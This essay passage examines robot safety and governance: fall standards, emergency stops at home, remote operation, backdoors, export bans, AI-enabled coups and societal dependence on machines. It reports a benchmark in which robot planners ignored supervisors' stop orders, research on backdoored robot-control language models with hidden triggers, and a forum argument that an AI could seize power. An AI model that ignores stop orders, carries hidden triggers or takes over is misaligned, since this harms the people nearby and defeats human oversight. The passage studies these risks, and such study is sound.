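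ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance. Work began in May 2025 and involved more than 120 experts from 17 countries by early 2026. The standard was at the committee draft stage in June 2026, and Franklin expects publication around May 2028. Its published scope covers robots with any number of legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces closed to the public. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under a human operator's control. A humanoid that someone drives from an office would therefore be outside the standard, although it would also fall in a power failure.

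Until then, the US standard R15.08 is the only one Prather and Keller found that does not exclude legged robots. ANSI, the US standards institute, lists it as reaffirmed in 2026. It covers industrial mobile robots, and the only cause of tipping it considers is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. A humanoid in a factory therefore has a partial standard now and a dedicated one in preparation. For a humanoid at home, ISO's draft refers readers to ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition does not address active balancing. A maker can still carry out its own risk assessment, but it has to decide what counts as a safe fall.

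### Who may press the button at home

Everyone near a factory robot can learn how to use its buttons, but the people around a home robot may include a four-year-old, a visiting nurse and a plumber who has never seen it. If only the owner could stop the robot, the others would have no protection whenever the owner was out. Anyone within reach should therefore be able to stop it, while restarting it can require a code or an adult.

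Children might press a stop button for fun, so a button that everyone is allowed to press is acceptable only if pressing it is harmless. Stopping a robot vacuum cleaner only leaves the floor dirty, but a humanoid that collapses when the power goes off could fall on the child who pressed the button. A maker could provide a large button that makes the robot kneel and a covered switch that cuts the power, for adults who know to stand clear. Someone in a panic may choose the wrong one, so the large button should be much easier to find.

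A button on the robot's body is no use to a person who can't get out of bed. A pendant or wall switch would help, provided the robot stops safely when it loses the signal. Voice commands are convenient, but a television can trigger them and noise can drown them out, so they should only supplement physical controls. China's industry ministry has proposed that users be able to turn off a humanoid's emotional mode with one touch, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), but this control is not an emergency stop.

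People may also disagree about whether a machine should stop. Suppose a robot is washing a man with dementia, and he shouts for it to stop but his daughter wants it to finish. The robot should stop, because it may be hurting him and he may be unable to explain what is wrong. His daughter can then finish washing him herself, if he agrees.

### When stopping is dangerous

*A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, from the British standards body BSI, lists helping people out of bed or the bath among the robots' tasks. Someone might press the stop button when a robot has lifted a woman halfway out of bed. If the power then goes off, a fixed hoist with brakes leaves her hanging, and a humanoid may fall with her. If the robot holds still, she is safe for a minute but not for an hour. She is in a safe state only when a bed or chair supports her and the robot has let go.

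Completing the lift automatically isn't always right either. If someone pressed the button because a strap is cutting into the woman's arm, moving further in the same direction would make the injury worse. The robot should instead hold still briefly, let a person choose between raising and lowering her, and lower her slowly if nobody responds. Even lowering her could be wrong if something is now lying on the bed. Much of the safety work therefore has to happen before the lift. The robot should start only if it has enough charge to finish or reverse the lift, a clear surface is within reach, and a carer could lower the woman by hand. The BSI guide similarly recommends that robots carrying people stop only where the passenger can safely get off.

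The separation formula does not protect the woman, because she is in the robot's arms throughout. The robot's protective stop has to respond to force or pressure instead. Prather and Keller regard holding a person this way as beyond the current standard for collaborative robots.

### Whether robots obey an order to stop

A person can also stop a robot with a software command, which leaves the motors powered. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested how four robot planners, the programs that choose a robot's next action, respond to such commands. In 25 of its 125 scenarios, which took place in simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, a supervisor intervened during a task to stop the robot, change its instructions or end a series of actions.

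| Planner | Detected the order | Complied | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| chooses actions that seem feasible | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| aims only to complete the task | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| writes its own program code | 56% | 40% | 92% |
| aims to complete the task, with added checks on permissions and changes | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The two planners that ignored every order look best if only completed tasks are counted. The planner with added checks had a low completion rate partly because the checks worked, since a robot that obeys an order to stop often leaves its task unfinished. The benchmark's measure of response time can also mislead, because planners that never responded have a delay of zero.

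Another 25 scenarios tested recovery from faults such as a failed grasp or a blocked path, and about 30% of them added a second fault. Qin and colleagues measured whether the planner dealt with the problem locally, called for help only when appropriate and avoided breaking rules. All four planners scored perfectly on the first two measures, even the one that blindly retried, which was the only one to break any rules. The planners completed only 44% to 48% of the tasks. The researchers conclude that these scenarios were not demanding enough, so the near-perfect scores are not evidence that robots recover well.

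The results on human orders are clearer, but the study's design partly determined them. Two planners had no means of detecting an order, while the fourth had a filter written for this kind of test. The researchers also wrote the rules that defined correct behaviour, and they used simplified imitations of two published planners. The comparison does show that a capable planner won't necessarily respond to a supervisor unless someone builds in that ability.

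The simulation tested software but not brakes or balance. A factory arm with a hard-wired stop button can halt even if its planning software does not respond to any command. A humanoid that has to kneel before its power goes off needs some of its software to keep working, so a failure to respond is more serious. Qin and colleagues have not yet shown that robots with higher scores cause fewer incidents in real use.

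## Who commands a machine after it is sold

A robot that obeys every order is safe only if the right people are giving the orders. Only the person holding a kettle controls it, but a connected robot keeps exchanging data with its maker long after the sale. Several other parties may also be able to access the robot, and its owner often doesn't know who they are.

### The chain of command

Whoever can update a connected robot's software has the most power over it, because an update can change what the robot does from then on, including who else may watch through its camera or drive it. Someone who can only watch learns about the household, and someone who can drive the robot controls it while the connection lasts. The table describes a typical home robot, though models differ.

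| Who | Update it | Watch through it | Drive it | Disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | can accept or postpone updates, on some models | yes, through an app | chooses tasks, sometimes steers | yes |
| Other people in the home | no | no | by voice, if the owner allows it | yes, with the stop button |
| Maker | yes, every unit at once | if the robot sends recordings | if it offers remote operation | yes, by an update or by closing its servers |
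| Supplier of the AI model | can change the model | if data passes through its servers | indirectly, since the model chooses actions | by withdrawing the model |
| Remote operator | no | during a session | during a session | during a session |
| State authority | by ordering the maker to | by ordering the maker to | by ordering the maker to | by an order or a ban |
| Intruder | depends on the weakness | depends on the weakness | depends on the weakness | depends on the weakness |

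A state rarely needs its own connection to a robot because it can order the maker to use the connection the maker already has. This makes the maker the most important point of control, since anyone who gains power over it can also control its robots.

### A person inside the home robot

The American company 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025 for NEO, a humanoid for the home. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. NEO has its own AI model for simple tasks. For a chore it does not know, the owner can book an "expert", a 1X employee in the United States who drives the robot with a virtual-reality headset. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early trial by a journalist in which NEO, driven by a person throughout, took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell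 while closing a dishwasher.

The expert can connect only at a time the owner has set, and only after the owner admits them by voice or phone. Light rings on the robot's head change colour during the session. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. The company also says that the robot works for owners who do not share their data, although its founder, Bernt Børnich, speaks of a social contract under which the first buyers supply data from their homes. SMARTmania points out that blurring people does not hide letters on a table, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it may not enter.

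These safeguards are better than what guests got at a Tesla event in October 2024, where people remotely controlled part of what the Optimus humanoids did as they served drinks. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not mention this on stage. But NEO's safeguards are promises from its maker, 1X, which could remove them if they run on software it can update.

Supporters of remotely driven robots reply that people already let plumbers and cleaners into their homes. The Robot Report suggests that 1X should offer NEO as a way for people to do housework or care work from miles away, provided that it discloses when a person is in control and protects the operators' anonymity. The comparison with a plumber is fair up to a point, but a remote session may leave a recording, and one stolen staff account might give access to many homes. Anonymity also makes it harder to complain about an operator,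 unless the company keeps a record of who was driving.

NEO's owner can drive it from anywhere with a phone app and a headset, and so could also use it to watch a partner or a nanny. A light that changes colour helps the person being watched only if they know what it means.

### When the maker closes

Jibo, a talking tabletop robot that cost about $900, played its owners a message in 2019 announcing that its servers would soon shut down. In December 2024 the American company Embodied told customers it was closing after a funding round failed. Its $799 robot for children, Moxie, could not hold a conversation without the company's servers, so parents had to explain to their children why it would stop talking. Embodied later helped prepare software that lets technically skilled owners run Moxie from a home computer.

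Neato, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners, shut down in 2023. Its German parent company, Vorwerk, promised to keep the online service going for at least five years but ended it after little more than two. Owners could still start the vacuum cleaners by pressing the button, but they could no longer control them from the app. This was a loss of convenience, whereas Moxie's owners lost almost everything because their robot's main purpose was conversation, which took place on the company's servers. Nobody attacked or even touched the robots in either case.

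When a robot's maker closes, the security updates also stop. The owner may be glad that nobody at the company can watch her any more, but she has no protection against weaknesses discovered later.

### Strangers at the controls

In 2024 strangers took over robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company Ecovacs in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the loudspeakers of some of them. The owners noticed because of the noise, so an intruder who stayed silent could have gone on watching them.

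Pictures can also leak without anyone hacking the robot. Test versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed people at home in 2020, including a woman on a toilet. The maker, iRobot, sent such images to a contractor whose workers labelled them for AI training, and some workers posted them in online groups. iRobot said that the robots were development models and that their users had agreed to the data collection, though that agreement presumably did not cover posting the images online.

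Researchers showed in 2025 that Unitree's humanoids and four-legged robots were sold with built-in access that strangers could exploit. Akalin and Giaretta (2026), in *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, call this a backdoor disguised as maintenance or user support. But a careless engineer could have created it just as easily as a company that wanted secret access, and the risk to the owner is much the same either way.

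Akalin and Giaretta also describe research in which language models that control robots contained hidden triggers. Such a model behaves normally until it encounters a certain word or situation, and can then make a driverless car accelerate towards an obstacle. A robot maker may buy such a model without knowing about the trigger, and ordinary testing will probably miss it.

### The dilemma of the off switch

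A remote off switch can prevent many injuries. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 humanoids and an update introduces a fault that injures one person a day for every 10,000 robots, or ten people a day in total. If the company writes to the owners and it takes a month to persuade them to switch their robots off, about 300 people get hurt. If the company can stop every robot remotely within an hour, it would prevent nearly all of these injuries.

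Whoever holds the same switch can stop all 100,000 robots for any other reason. The maker could use it against customers who stop paying, a government could shut down the robots in a region that opposes it, and an intruder who gained control of the switch could demand a ransom. Without the switch, a fault does more damage, but nobody can stop all the robots at once.

States already treat remote off switches as a threat when someone else controls them. In July 2026, the US government judged foreign-made power inverters an unacceptable risk. Inverters convert current from solar panels and batteries for use in the grid. One reason the government gave was that foreign firms could turn them off remotely. An official in the producing country might call the same function a safety feature.

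Limiting what the switch can do reduces the danger. Its holder might be able to order a safe stop, which takes into account whether a robot is holding someone, but not to steer the robot or watch through it. But a maker that can rewrite the robot's software can remove these limits, so they are secure only if they sit in a separate part of the machine that ordinary updates can't change.

### How scanning duties could reach the home

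In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online. Critics call it "Chat Control", because the original version would have let authorities require communication services to scan everyone's messages. Akalin and Giaretta argue that the law could also reach robots, in four steps:

1. It covers "interpersonal communications services", a broad term from EU telecoms law for services through which people exchange information directly over a network.
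2. Some robots provide such a service. A school in Edsbyn, Sweden, offers pupils who can't attend a small robot called AV1, which takes their place in the classroom. More than 1,600 of these robots were active in Europe in December 2021.
3. A robot that anyone can buy on the same terms counts as publicly available, so its provider falls under the law.
4. Providers must assess the risk of abuse that remains after they have taken countermeasures. Since the risk never reaches zero, they always have a reason to monitor more.

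A robot might also come under the rules for hosting services if, for example, it stores a patient's video note for a carer online.

There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen. In late 2025 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the scanning mandate from its version and made such measures formally voluntary. Neither the proposal nor its explanatory memorandum mentions robots. The telecoms definition excludes services in which communication is only a "minor ancillary feature", so a laundry robot with a call function would probably be exempt. The EU institutions were still negotiating when Akalin and Giaretta wrote. Akalin and Giaretta say they want to prevent certain futures rather than predict them.

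They imagine a care robot that tells the healthcare provider when an old man jokes about skipping his pills, and later refuses to open the door for him. The proposed law on child abuse material would not require either, so the example depends on lawmakers extending the duty later. Their technical point is stronger and does not depend on this particular law. A function that lets an authority inspect the data passing through a robot creates another way to access it, and nobody can build one that only authorised people can ever use.

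### Command across borders

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission, whose approval most electronic devices need before sale, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The notice, FCC (2026), quotes a warning from the government's security agencies that others could use such robots to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". CAICT's *United States* (2026) summarises the definition as covering robots that move on land, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), work at a distance from their operator, and have sensors, a network connection and control software. Read literally, this would include many robot vacuum cleaners, but the definition excludes fixed industrial arms, drones, connected cars and medical devices.

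Most humanoid robots sold in the United States come from abroad, particularly China, according to RTHK's *China hits back at US import ban on humanoid robots* (2026). The ban blocks only new models, according to the FCC's fact sheet. Shops can still import and sell models that already have approval, owners can keep theirs, and federal agencies can go on buying and using them. The Department of War can also exempt a robot from the ban. The ban limits how many more robots arrive but leaves in place those already in American homes and offices, which would be the immediate danger if foreign governments could commandeer them.

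The listing would also have restricted changes to the software of robots that Americans already own. The FCC therefore suspended some of its own rules so that these robots can get updates that protect consumers, such as security patches, until at least 1 January 2029. The patches arrive through the same channel that could carry the feared commands. If the suspension ends in 2029, the restriction, which is meant to protect Americans from insecure robots, would make their existing robots less secure.

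The passages in the notice describe what foreign powers could do and cite no case in which one took over a robot. The weakness in Unitree's robots shows the worry is reasonable. But the rule depends on where a robot was produced, not on the producer's nationality or who can update the robot. An American-made robot with poor security could be just as easy for an intruder to take over.

China has its own controls, aimed at what leaves the country. From 29 December 2026, exporters need a licence for certain robots with legs, as reported in Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026). A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of several criteria, among them these:

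| Criterion | Legged robots | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight including batteries | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Obstacle it can climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Radio or satellite communication is also on the list. Read literally, that would cover almost every robot dog, so the rule's reach depends heavily on how officials apply it. Two-legged robots are exempt unless someone can assemble them into a controlled type. DT Next's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* attributes the exemption to their limited military use. According to The Standard's *China to impose export controls on some legged robots, related items*, China's commerce ministry names reconnaissance and bomb disposal as the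 military uses that concern it, and says it will approve applications that meet the requirements.

The exemption for humanoids may matter less than it seems, because China also controls exports of four kinds of software for all types of legged robots, including operating systems and the platforms that link robots to the cloud. If officials treated an update as an export, the owner of a Chinese humanoid abroad might depend on a Chinese licence for each new version. Chinese companies make nearly 70% of the four-legged robots sold worldwide, by the Chinese government's count, so many owners of those robots could be in the same position.

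### The argument from machines that cannot refuse

All these cases concern somebody gaining power over machines. A further argument is that such power is more dangerous than power over people, because people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make it in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), which deals with small groups that might use AI to seize a country. The part that bears on robots has four premises:

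1. Anyone who wants to seize or abuse power needs many people to carry out orders.
2. Those people sometimes refuse, and leaders hold back because they know this.
3. Machines that replace them cannot refuse.
4. A few people can hold command over very many machines.

Replacing people with machines removes a check on those in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that a government cannot do too much harm to the groups its soldiers and police come from, because those forces may overthrow it or let others do so. Officers can also refuse an order. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take over the government.

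The first premise is much weaker for civilian machines than for armies. Vacuum cleaners and soft 30-kilogram humanoids that struggle with a dishwasher are too weak and clumsy to seize a capital. But household robots could make surveillance much easier. A secret police force once needed thousands of informants to learn what people said at home, and some of them kept quiet or warned their neighbours. With a camera-equipped robot in every home, a few technicians might be enough. Perlo and colleagues similarly warn that people in governments or companies could use the data these robots collect to suppress dissent.

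History only partly supports the second premise. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But soldiers have also carried out massacres, and informants have reported their friends. An officer who can refuse to beat a protester can also refuse to protect one. The argument requires only that refusal be common enough for leaders to fear it, not that people usually do the right thing.

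The third premise is false if taken literally, because makers can program a machine to reject orders. 1X, for example, has blocked NEO from cooking for now. But whoever controls the updates can remove such a limit overnight, while a general can't remove a soldier's conscience. The premise should therefore say that whoever writes a machine's software decides which orders it refuses. This premise also doesn't apply to remotely driven robots, because a 1X expert can put down the headset and report what she was told to do. If NEO learns to work without experts, this check disappears along with the privacy problem.

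Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the machine. The five million industrial robots come from many makers, and an arm that replays a fixed program doesn't need an internet connection, so no single person could command them all. But a single update can reach every unit in one maker's connected fleet, and a government can put pressure on all the makers in its territory.

In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one objection is that a person who seizes power with AI may not keep it. He would have to trust the AI with few humans to check it, which would make it easy for a system with other aims to take over. This is hardly reassuring for the public, since it would replace one unaccountable ruler with another, but it might deter a would-be ruler who understood the risk.

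The argument is strongest for police and military robots. For civilian machines, it gives a good reason to worry about mass surveillance and mass shutdowns, but not yet about robots that overpower people. It also holds only if nobody puts other checks in place, and several are available.

### Ways to divide command

The simplest remedy is to make a robot's basic functions work offline. If Moxie had been able to hold a simple conversation offline, its maker's closure would have mattered much less. Akalin and Giaretta recommend "local-first processing", in which the robot processes data itself, leaving less for an intruder or an authority to collect. However, a computer small enough to fit in the robot may run only a weaker model. Makers also want data from homes to improve their models. Federated learning partly addresses this by having each robot train a copy of the model at home and send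 back only the changes, but someone who tampers with one copy can corrupt the shared model.

Split authority means that no single party can take the most dangerous steps alone. An update that changes how a robot moves might need approval from both the maker and an independent body. This would slow down urgent repairs, so the approval required should depend on the step. One person could be enough to stop a single robot, while stopping a whole fleet could require two parties to agree. Nobody outside the home should be able to switch on a camera without the householder's consent. The independent body would add no protection if it approved every request.

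If access were logged, householders could see who had connected to the robot, when, and what they did, so the owner of a hacked vacuum cleaner could discover a silent intruder. The log has to be stored where neither the maker nor an intruder can alter it, and everyone in the household should be able to read it, since the owner may be the one using the robot to watch the others. Logging does not prevent misuse, but remote operators who know that someone may read the log have a reason to behave. The log also needs to identify the machine, which is one use for the tamper-proof identity numbers China has proposed for humanoids.

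The law could also require makers to hand over control of their machines when they close. Vorwerk's broken promise about Neato shows why voluntary promises aren't enough. A bankrupt company has neither the staff nor the money to prepare a handover, so makers would have to deposit their software and access keys with a third party while still in business, and update them with each new version. Publishing the software and keys would suit a vacuum cleaner, but with a heavy humanoid it could also help strangers take control of units that no longer get security updates. For those machines, a successor company or a public body could receive the keys, or the last update could switch off everything that needs a connection.

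The recordings need a separate rule, because a buyer of the bankrupt company's assets may be more interested in them than in the robots. China's draft standard for humanoid robots would require all data stored in a robot to be irreversibly deleted when it goes out of service, according to 24 Chasa (2026). Deleting the copies on the maker's servers would require a separate rule.

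## Whether a society can become unable to do without its machines

When Moxie's maker closed, families lost a talking robot and carried on without it. A hospital that relied on one company's robots to move beds, meals and medicines would struggle much more if that company closed. Dividing command over machines makes them harder to abuse, but even a society with honest makers and complete access logs might be unable to switch its machines off, because too few people could still do the work.

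### The argument from dependence

1. Each time people hand a task to machines, the handover makes sense by itself.
2. The skills, staff and tools for doing the task by hand then disappear.
3. The automated systems come to rely on one another, so stopping one stops others.
4. Withdrawing the machines eventually costs more than people can bear.
5. A society that cannot withdraw its machines has lost control of them, even if no machine ever rebelled or broke down.

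Evidence can support or undermine the claims about handovers, skills, links and costs. Whether such a society has lost control depends on what "control" means, so someone could accept all of those claims and still deny that control has been lost.

### Four versions

The English writer Samuel Butler published an article, "Darwin among the Machines", in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. It grew into *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about an imaginary country, whose narrator reads a treatise called the "Book of the Machines". The treatise argues that people already spend their lives tending machines, and that a servant can become a master by steps too small to notice. A rival replies that machines are only extra limbs, and that a spade simply lengthens a man's forearm. The Erewhonians side with the treatise and, after a long dispute over whether to spare a laundry mangle, destroy every machine invented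 in the previous 271 years. Butler contributed the idea that control could pass to machines gradually, and the dispute over the mangle shows how hard it is to decide afterwards which machines to give up.

Butler's author expected machines to evolve, but the political theorist Langdon Winner did not rely on that assumption in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* recounts that he asked "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?", meaning that a technological society may have requirements that bind whoever holds office. He also distinguished dependence from interdependence. A household depends on the electricity company, but losing that household would barely affect the company.

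Winner borrowed the medical term "apraxia", an inability to make coordinated movements, to describe a whole system stopping or falling into chaos when one important link fails. Fear of apraxia creates a moral duty to keep every major system running, and makes any outsider who tampers with one look malicious. On this account, dependence limits a society long before anything collapses, because people stop considering changes that might interrupt service.

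The best-known statement of the argument is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy (2000) quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. Kaczynski expected people to depend on machines for judgement as well as labour. They would let machines make more and more decisions because the results would be better, until the decisions that kept society running were too complex for people to make. People would then be "so dependent on them that turning them off would amount to suicide".

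Joy himself added that a series of small, individually sensible advances can build up great power and great danger. His main worry was that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines could copy themselves. This danger is separate from dependence, since a machine that copies itself can spread whether or not anyone relies on it.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why people might see the problem and still not turn back. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose out to companies that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. The paper also argues that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If machines replace that labour, people will still depend on the system but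 it will no longer depend on them, as with Winner's household and electricity company, but on the scale of a country. The paper covers AI in general, including AI that replaces thinking, so robots are only part of its subject.

### How fast skills disappear

The easiest claim to accept is that each handover makes sense. Winner quotes the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim, who ran an institution for severely disturbed children and examined every new device before adopting it. The advantages were obvious at once, but the drawbacks often appeared only after long use, when the staff relied on the device too much to give it up over a small drawback. Together, the small drawbacks changed life in the institution for the worse. This is one man's experience, but he was looking for the problem, which most buyers don't do.

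A workforce can lose a skill through staff turnover, even if nobody forgets it. Suppose a warehouse with 100 packers gives all the packing to robots, and 15% of the staff leave each year. If their replacements never learn to pack, 44 people who can pack remain after five years and 20 after ten. If the warehouse also cuts its staff to 30 at the start, about six remain after ten years. Those who stay may forget the skill too, as Bainbridge observed of operators who only watch. Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss can start before the robots arrive, through what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which neither firms nor workers want to invest in a skill that a machine may soon replace.

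If only six people in a warehouse can still pack by hand, they may be enough to rebuild the skill. If each person who can pack trains four newcomers a month, the warehouse has 30 packers after one month and 150 after two. Landing an airliner by hand or spotting a small growth during an endoscopy takes years to learn, and hardly anyone practises either outside work. Many robots take over lifting, carrying and cleaning, which people also do at home, so these skills survive better than the supply of workers. The exceptions include lifting a frail person safely and running a chemical plant whose controls nobody has touched.

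People who lose a skill to machines lose control only when rebuilding the skill would take longer than they can wait. A care home can't go two days without someone who knows how to turn a bedridden resident, while a town can manage for two months without its parcels.

### How systems come to rely on one another

Winner gives two examples of apraxia: the 1965 blackout on the US East Coast, which was an accident, and the energy crisis after the 1973 Middle East war, which involved deliberate intervention. The same links make a society vulnerable to both accidents and deliberate intervention. But both crises ended and the affected countries went on using electricity and oil, so the examples show that interruptions are harmful, not that people had no way to respond.

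A chain of systems is less reliable than any of its parts. A system that works 99.9% of the time is out of action for about nine hours a year. A service that needs ten such systems is out of action for about 88 hours a year if their failures never overlap. Circular dependence is worse because it can prevent a restart. If warehouse robots need electricity, and the electricity company needs spare parts that only those robots can fetch, neither can restart after a long failure unless somebody can open the warehouse and find the parts by hand.

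Robots vary greatly in how closely they are linked. A factory arm that replays a fixed program needs little besides power, while a fleet that relies on its maker's servers can stop everywhere at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. This prediction is more specific than the argument from dependence, which could be correct even if no such event happened.

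### What withdrawal would cost now

Factories give a rough idea of how close countries are to being unable to do without their robots. South Korean factories have 1,066 robots per 10,000 employees, while the average country has 152. If each robot does the work of two people, spread over several shifts, replacing them all would take about 21% more workers in South Korea and about 3% more in the average country. If each does the work of five, the figures are 53% and 8%. Both assumptions about the robots' output are guesses, and the calculation ignores work that needs more precision than a human hand has. Still, it suggests that withdrawing industrial robots would be painful but bearable for the average country, while South Korea might already find it very hard.

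### Objections

People already depend on electricity without concluding that the power grid rules them. Governments regulate it, and engineers replace one power station while the others keep running. Winner quotes the nuclear chemist Glenn Seaborg, who similarly wrote that people built technology and can tear it down or modify it at will. Winner called the idea of dismantling and rebuilding all of it almost pure fantasy. But Seaborg is right that people can replace parts of it, which is how they govern a grid.

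This objection defeats the argument's conclusion as stated. A society that depends on its grid has lost only one part of control, the ability to do without the grid. But this leaves it with no fallback, so it has to be much surer that it can understand, direct and stop the grid. That is easier with a grid than with machines that run on learned models, whose behaviour engineers can't fully predict. Kaczynski's scenario combines dependence with decisions that nobody can follow, so people really would have little control left.

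Another objection is that depending on something is different from obeying it. A man who depends completely on a pacemaker takes no orders from it. But if only one person can replace the battery, he has to obey that person's demands. Dependence on robots likewise gives power to their makers and owners, and one effect, the weaker bargaining position of workers, is already familiar.

People may also change their aims to suit the means available, such as machines. Winner called this "reverse adaptation", according to an excerpt published by Mars Hill Audio. Staff at a care home might, without being told to, start to define good care as the number of times a robot turns each resident, because the robot records that number but not conversation.

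The computer designer Danny Hillis was more relaxed and told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. They probably would, but people can also get used to a bad arrangement, as Bettelheim's staff had.

Competition between robot makers helps a hospital whose supplier raises its prices or goes bankrupt, because the hospital can buy from another. It offers little protection against a fault that affects every maker, such as a flaw in an AI model they all license, or against a trade dispute with China, which makes most four-legged robots. Changing suppliers also doesn't bring back staff who have left. Competition may even speed up their departure, because a hospital that pays for spare staff looks inefficient beside one that doesn't.

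*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming, openly or not, that technological progress continues without interruption. This criticism matters for Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that machines will outcompete people at nearly everything, but much less for dependence on robots, because a society can come to rely on mediocre machines. A care home that had dismissed its night staff, for example, would still need its robots if progress stopped.

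### A care home without its robots

Suppose a care home has 60 residents who each need three hours of work a day, 180 hours in total. People do 120 of those hours, in 16 shifts of 7.5 hours, and robots do the other 60. The robots spend 36 hours on basic care that can't wait, such as lifting, turning and feeding, and 24 hours on laundry, cleaning and fetching, which can wait a week. An hour of a carer's time costs €25. Then a faulty update disables the robots for seven days.

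If each carer on shift works an extra hour, the home gains 16 hours a day. It postpones the laundry and still lacks 20 hours of basic care. The outcome depends on which staffing policy the home chose beforehand:

| Policy | Extra wages per year | Missing basic care | If 20 homes fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean: staff only for work the robots don't do | none | 20 hours a day, unless agency carers come | 400 hours a day, probably too much for the agencies |
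| Reserve list: 12 trained people who each work one paid shift a month | €27,000 | none | none, unless the homes list the same people |
| Full staffing: 24 shifts a day, with the robots' help used to give residents more time | €547,500 | none | none |

The reserve list adds 2.5% to the wage bill, compared with 50% for full staffing. Covering the staffing gap takes three extra shifts a day, so each person on the list works about two shifts during the week.

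A manager can reasonably choose the lean policy. If the machines fail only in her home, she can hire agency carers for the missing 140 hours, which costs €8,400 even at €60 an hour. If she expects one such week every ten years, the reserve list costs €270,000 for each failure it covers. Her calculation goes wrong only if the machines fail in many homes in the same week, as a shared software fault would cause them to. Twenty lean homes would then need 53 extra carers a day between them, from agencies that had planned for one or two homes. No manager can solve this alone, and each has a reason to leave it to the others.

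The table's figures also depend on carers being able to lift people by hand. In a lean home that has used robots for ten years, many carers may never have done it, so some of the extra hours would be spent learning or lost to back injuries.

### Remedies and their price

Reserve staff are the most direct remedy. In the care home, a small, practised reserve can cost about a twentieth as much as full staffing, because it covers only the work that can't wait. A public body would have to check the reserve lists for duplicates, since the same nurse could be on three of them. It would probably also have to require or subsidise reserves, because managers who do the sums honestly will often decide not to pay for them.

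Drills test whether the reserve works. Winner proposed a similar exercise, which he called "epistemological Luddism", in which people would disconnect a system temporarily, by advance agreement and without endangering anyone, to learn what they had come to need it for. A care home might discover that the only record of which residents had been turned in the night was stored on the robots. Four drill days a year would cost the example home €6,000 if people did all the robots' work, or nothing extra if the reserve carers did their monthly shifts on those days. Starting with one corridor reduces the risk to residents. Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in each shift would keep skills fresher, but it slows down ordinary work.

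Interchangeable parts and software would let a home run one maker's robots with another maker's batteries, spare parts or control program. Failures caused by one company would then end sooner, and customers could leave that company more easily. Makers might resist losing some of their hold over customers, and a robot designed around a common standard may perform worse than one designed as a whole. Standard components also carry a safety risk, because a flaw in one affects every robot that uses it. Even if all its robots were interchangeable, a country could still have nobody able to do the work without them.

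Winner suggested that non-experts should be able to understand new technology, that it should be easy to change, and that people should rank technologies lower the more dependence they create. He also admitted that small local systems can cost enormously more than large networks, giving the example of an aluminium plant in the vacant lot next door, and he doubted that anyone yet knew how to build the alternative. His ranking by dependence still helps in choosing between two robots that do the same job. For example, a lifting robot that a carer can wind down by hand creates less dependence than one she can't.

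Governments could also limit full automation in essential services by requiring a hospital, waterworks or care home to show, in an unannounced drill, that it can provide basic service for a set number of days without its robots. This would be better than fixing the number of staff, which would keep people in jobs even where a few could manage in an emergency. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI sacrifice some of its benefits, that companies have more reason to evade the rules when the sacrifice is larger, and that countries which accept limits may fall behind those that don't. They expect such measures to be stopgaps. Their warning applies most to limits on a whole economy. A rule for the few services where a failure would hurt people within days would sacrifice much less, and a foreign rival gains little when a town keeps enough people to run its own waterworks.

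## Robots, jobs and the say of workers

People who can still do a job by hand are useful in an emergency. They also have something to bargain with, because their employer would miss them if they stopped work. The warehouse workers who took their orders from software had no say in it, and many people expect robots to make such workplaces common, for these reasons:

1. Robots do work that firms used to pay people for, so firms employ fewer people or pay them less.
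2. Workers whom a firm can replace have less bargaining power, because their refusal to work costs the firm less.
3. Workers with less bargaining power lose influence over how firms use machines.
4. They also lose influence over governments, which listened to them partly because they were organised.

Job loss is among the commonest fears in surveys about robots, and economists have studied it far more than the other steps.

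### Job losses in American regions

If robots take over a tenth of the work in a factory with 1,000 workers, the factory needs only 900 people for the same output. If the robots also make its goods cheaper and customers buy 5% more, it needs 945. Output would have to rise by about 11% to bring back all 1,000 jobs.

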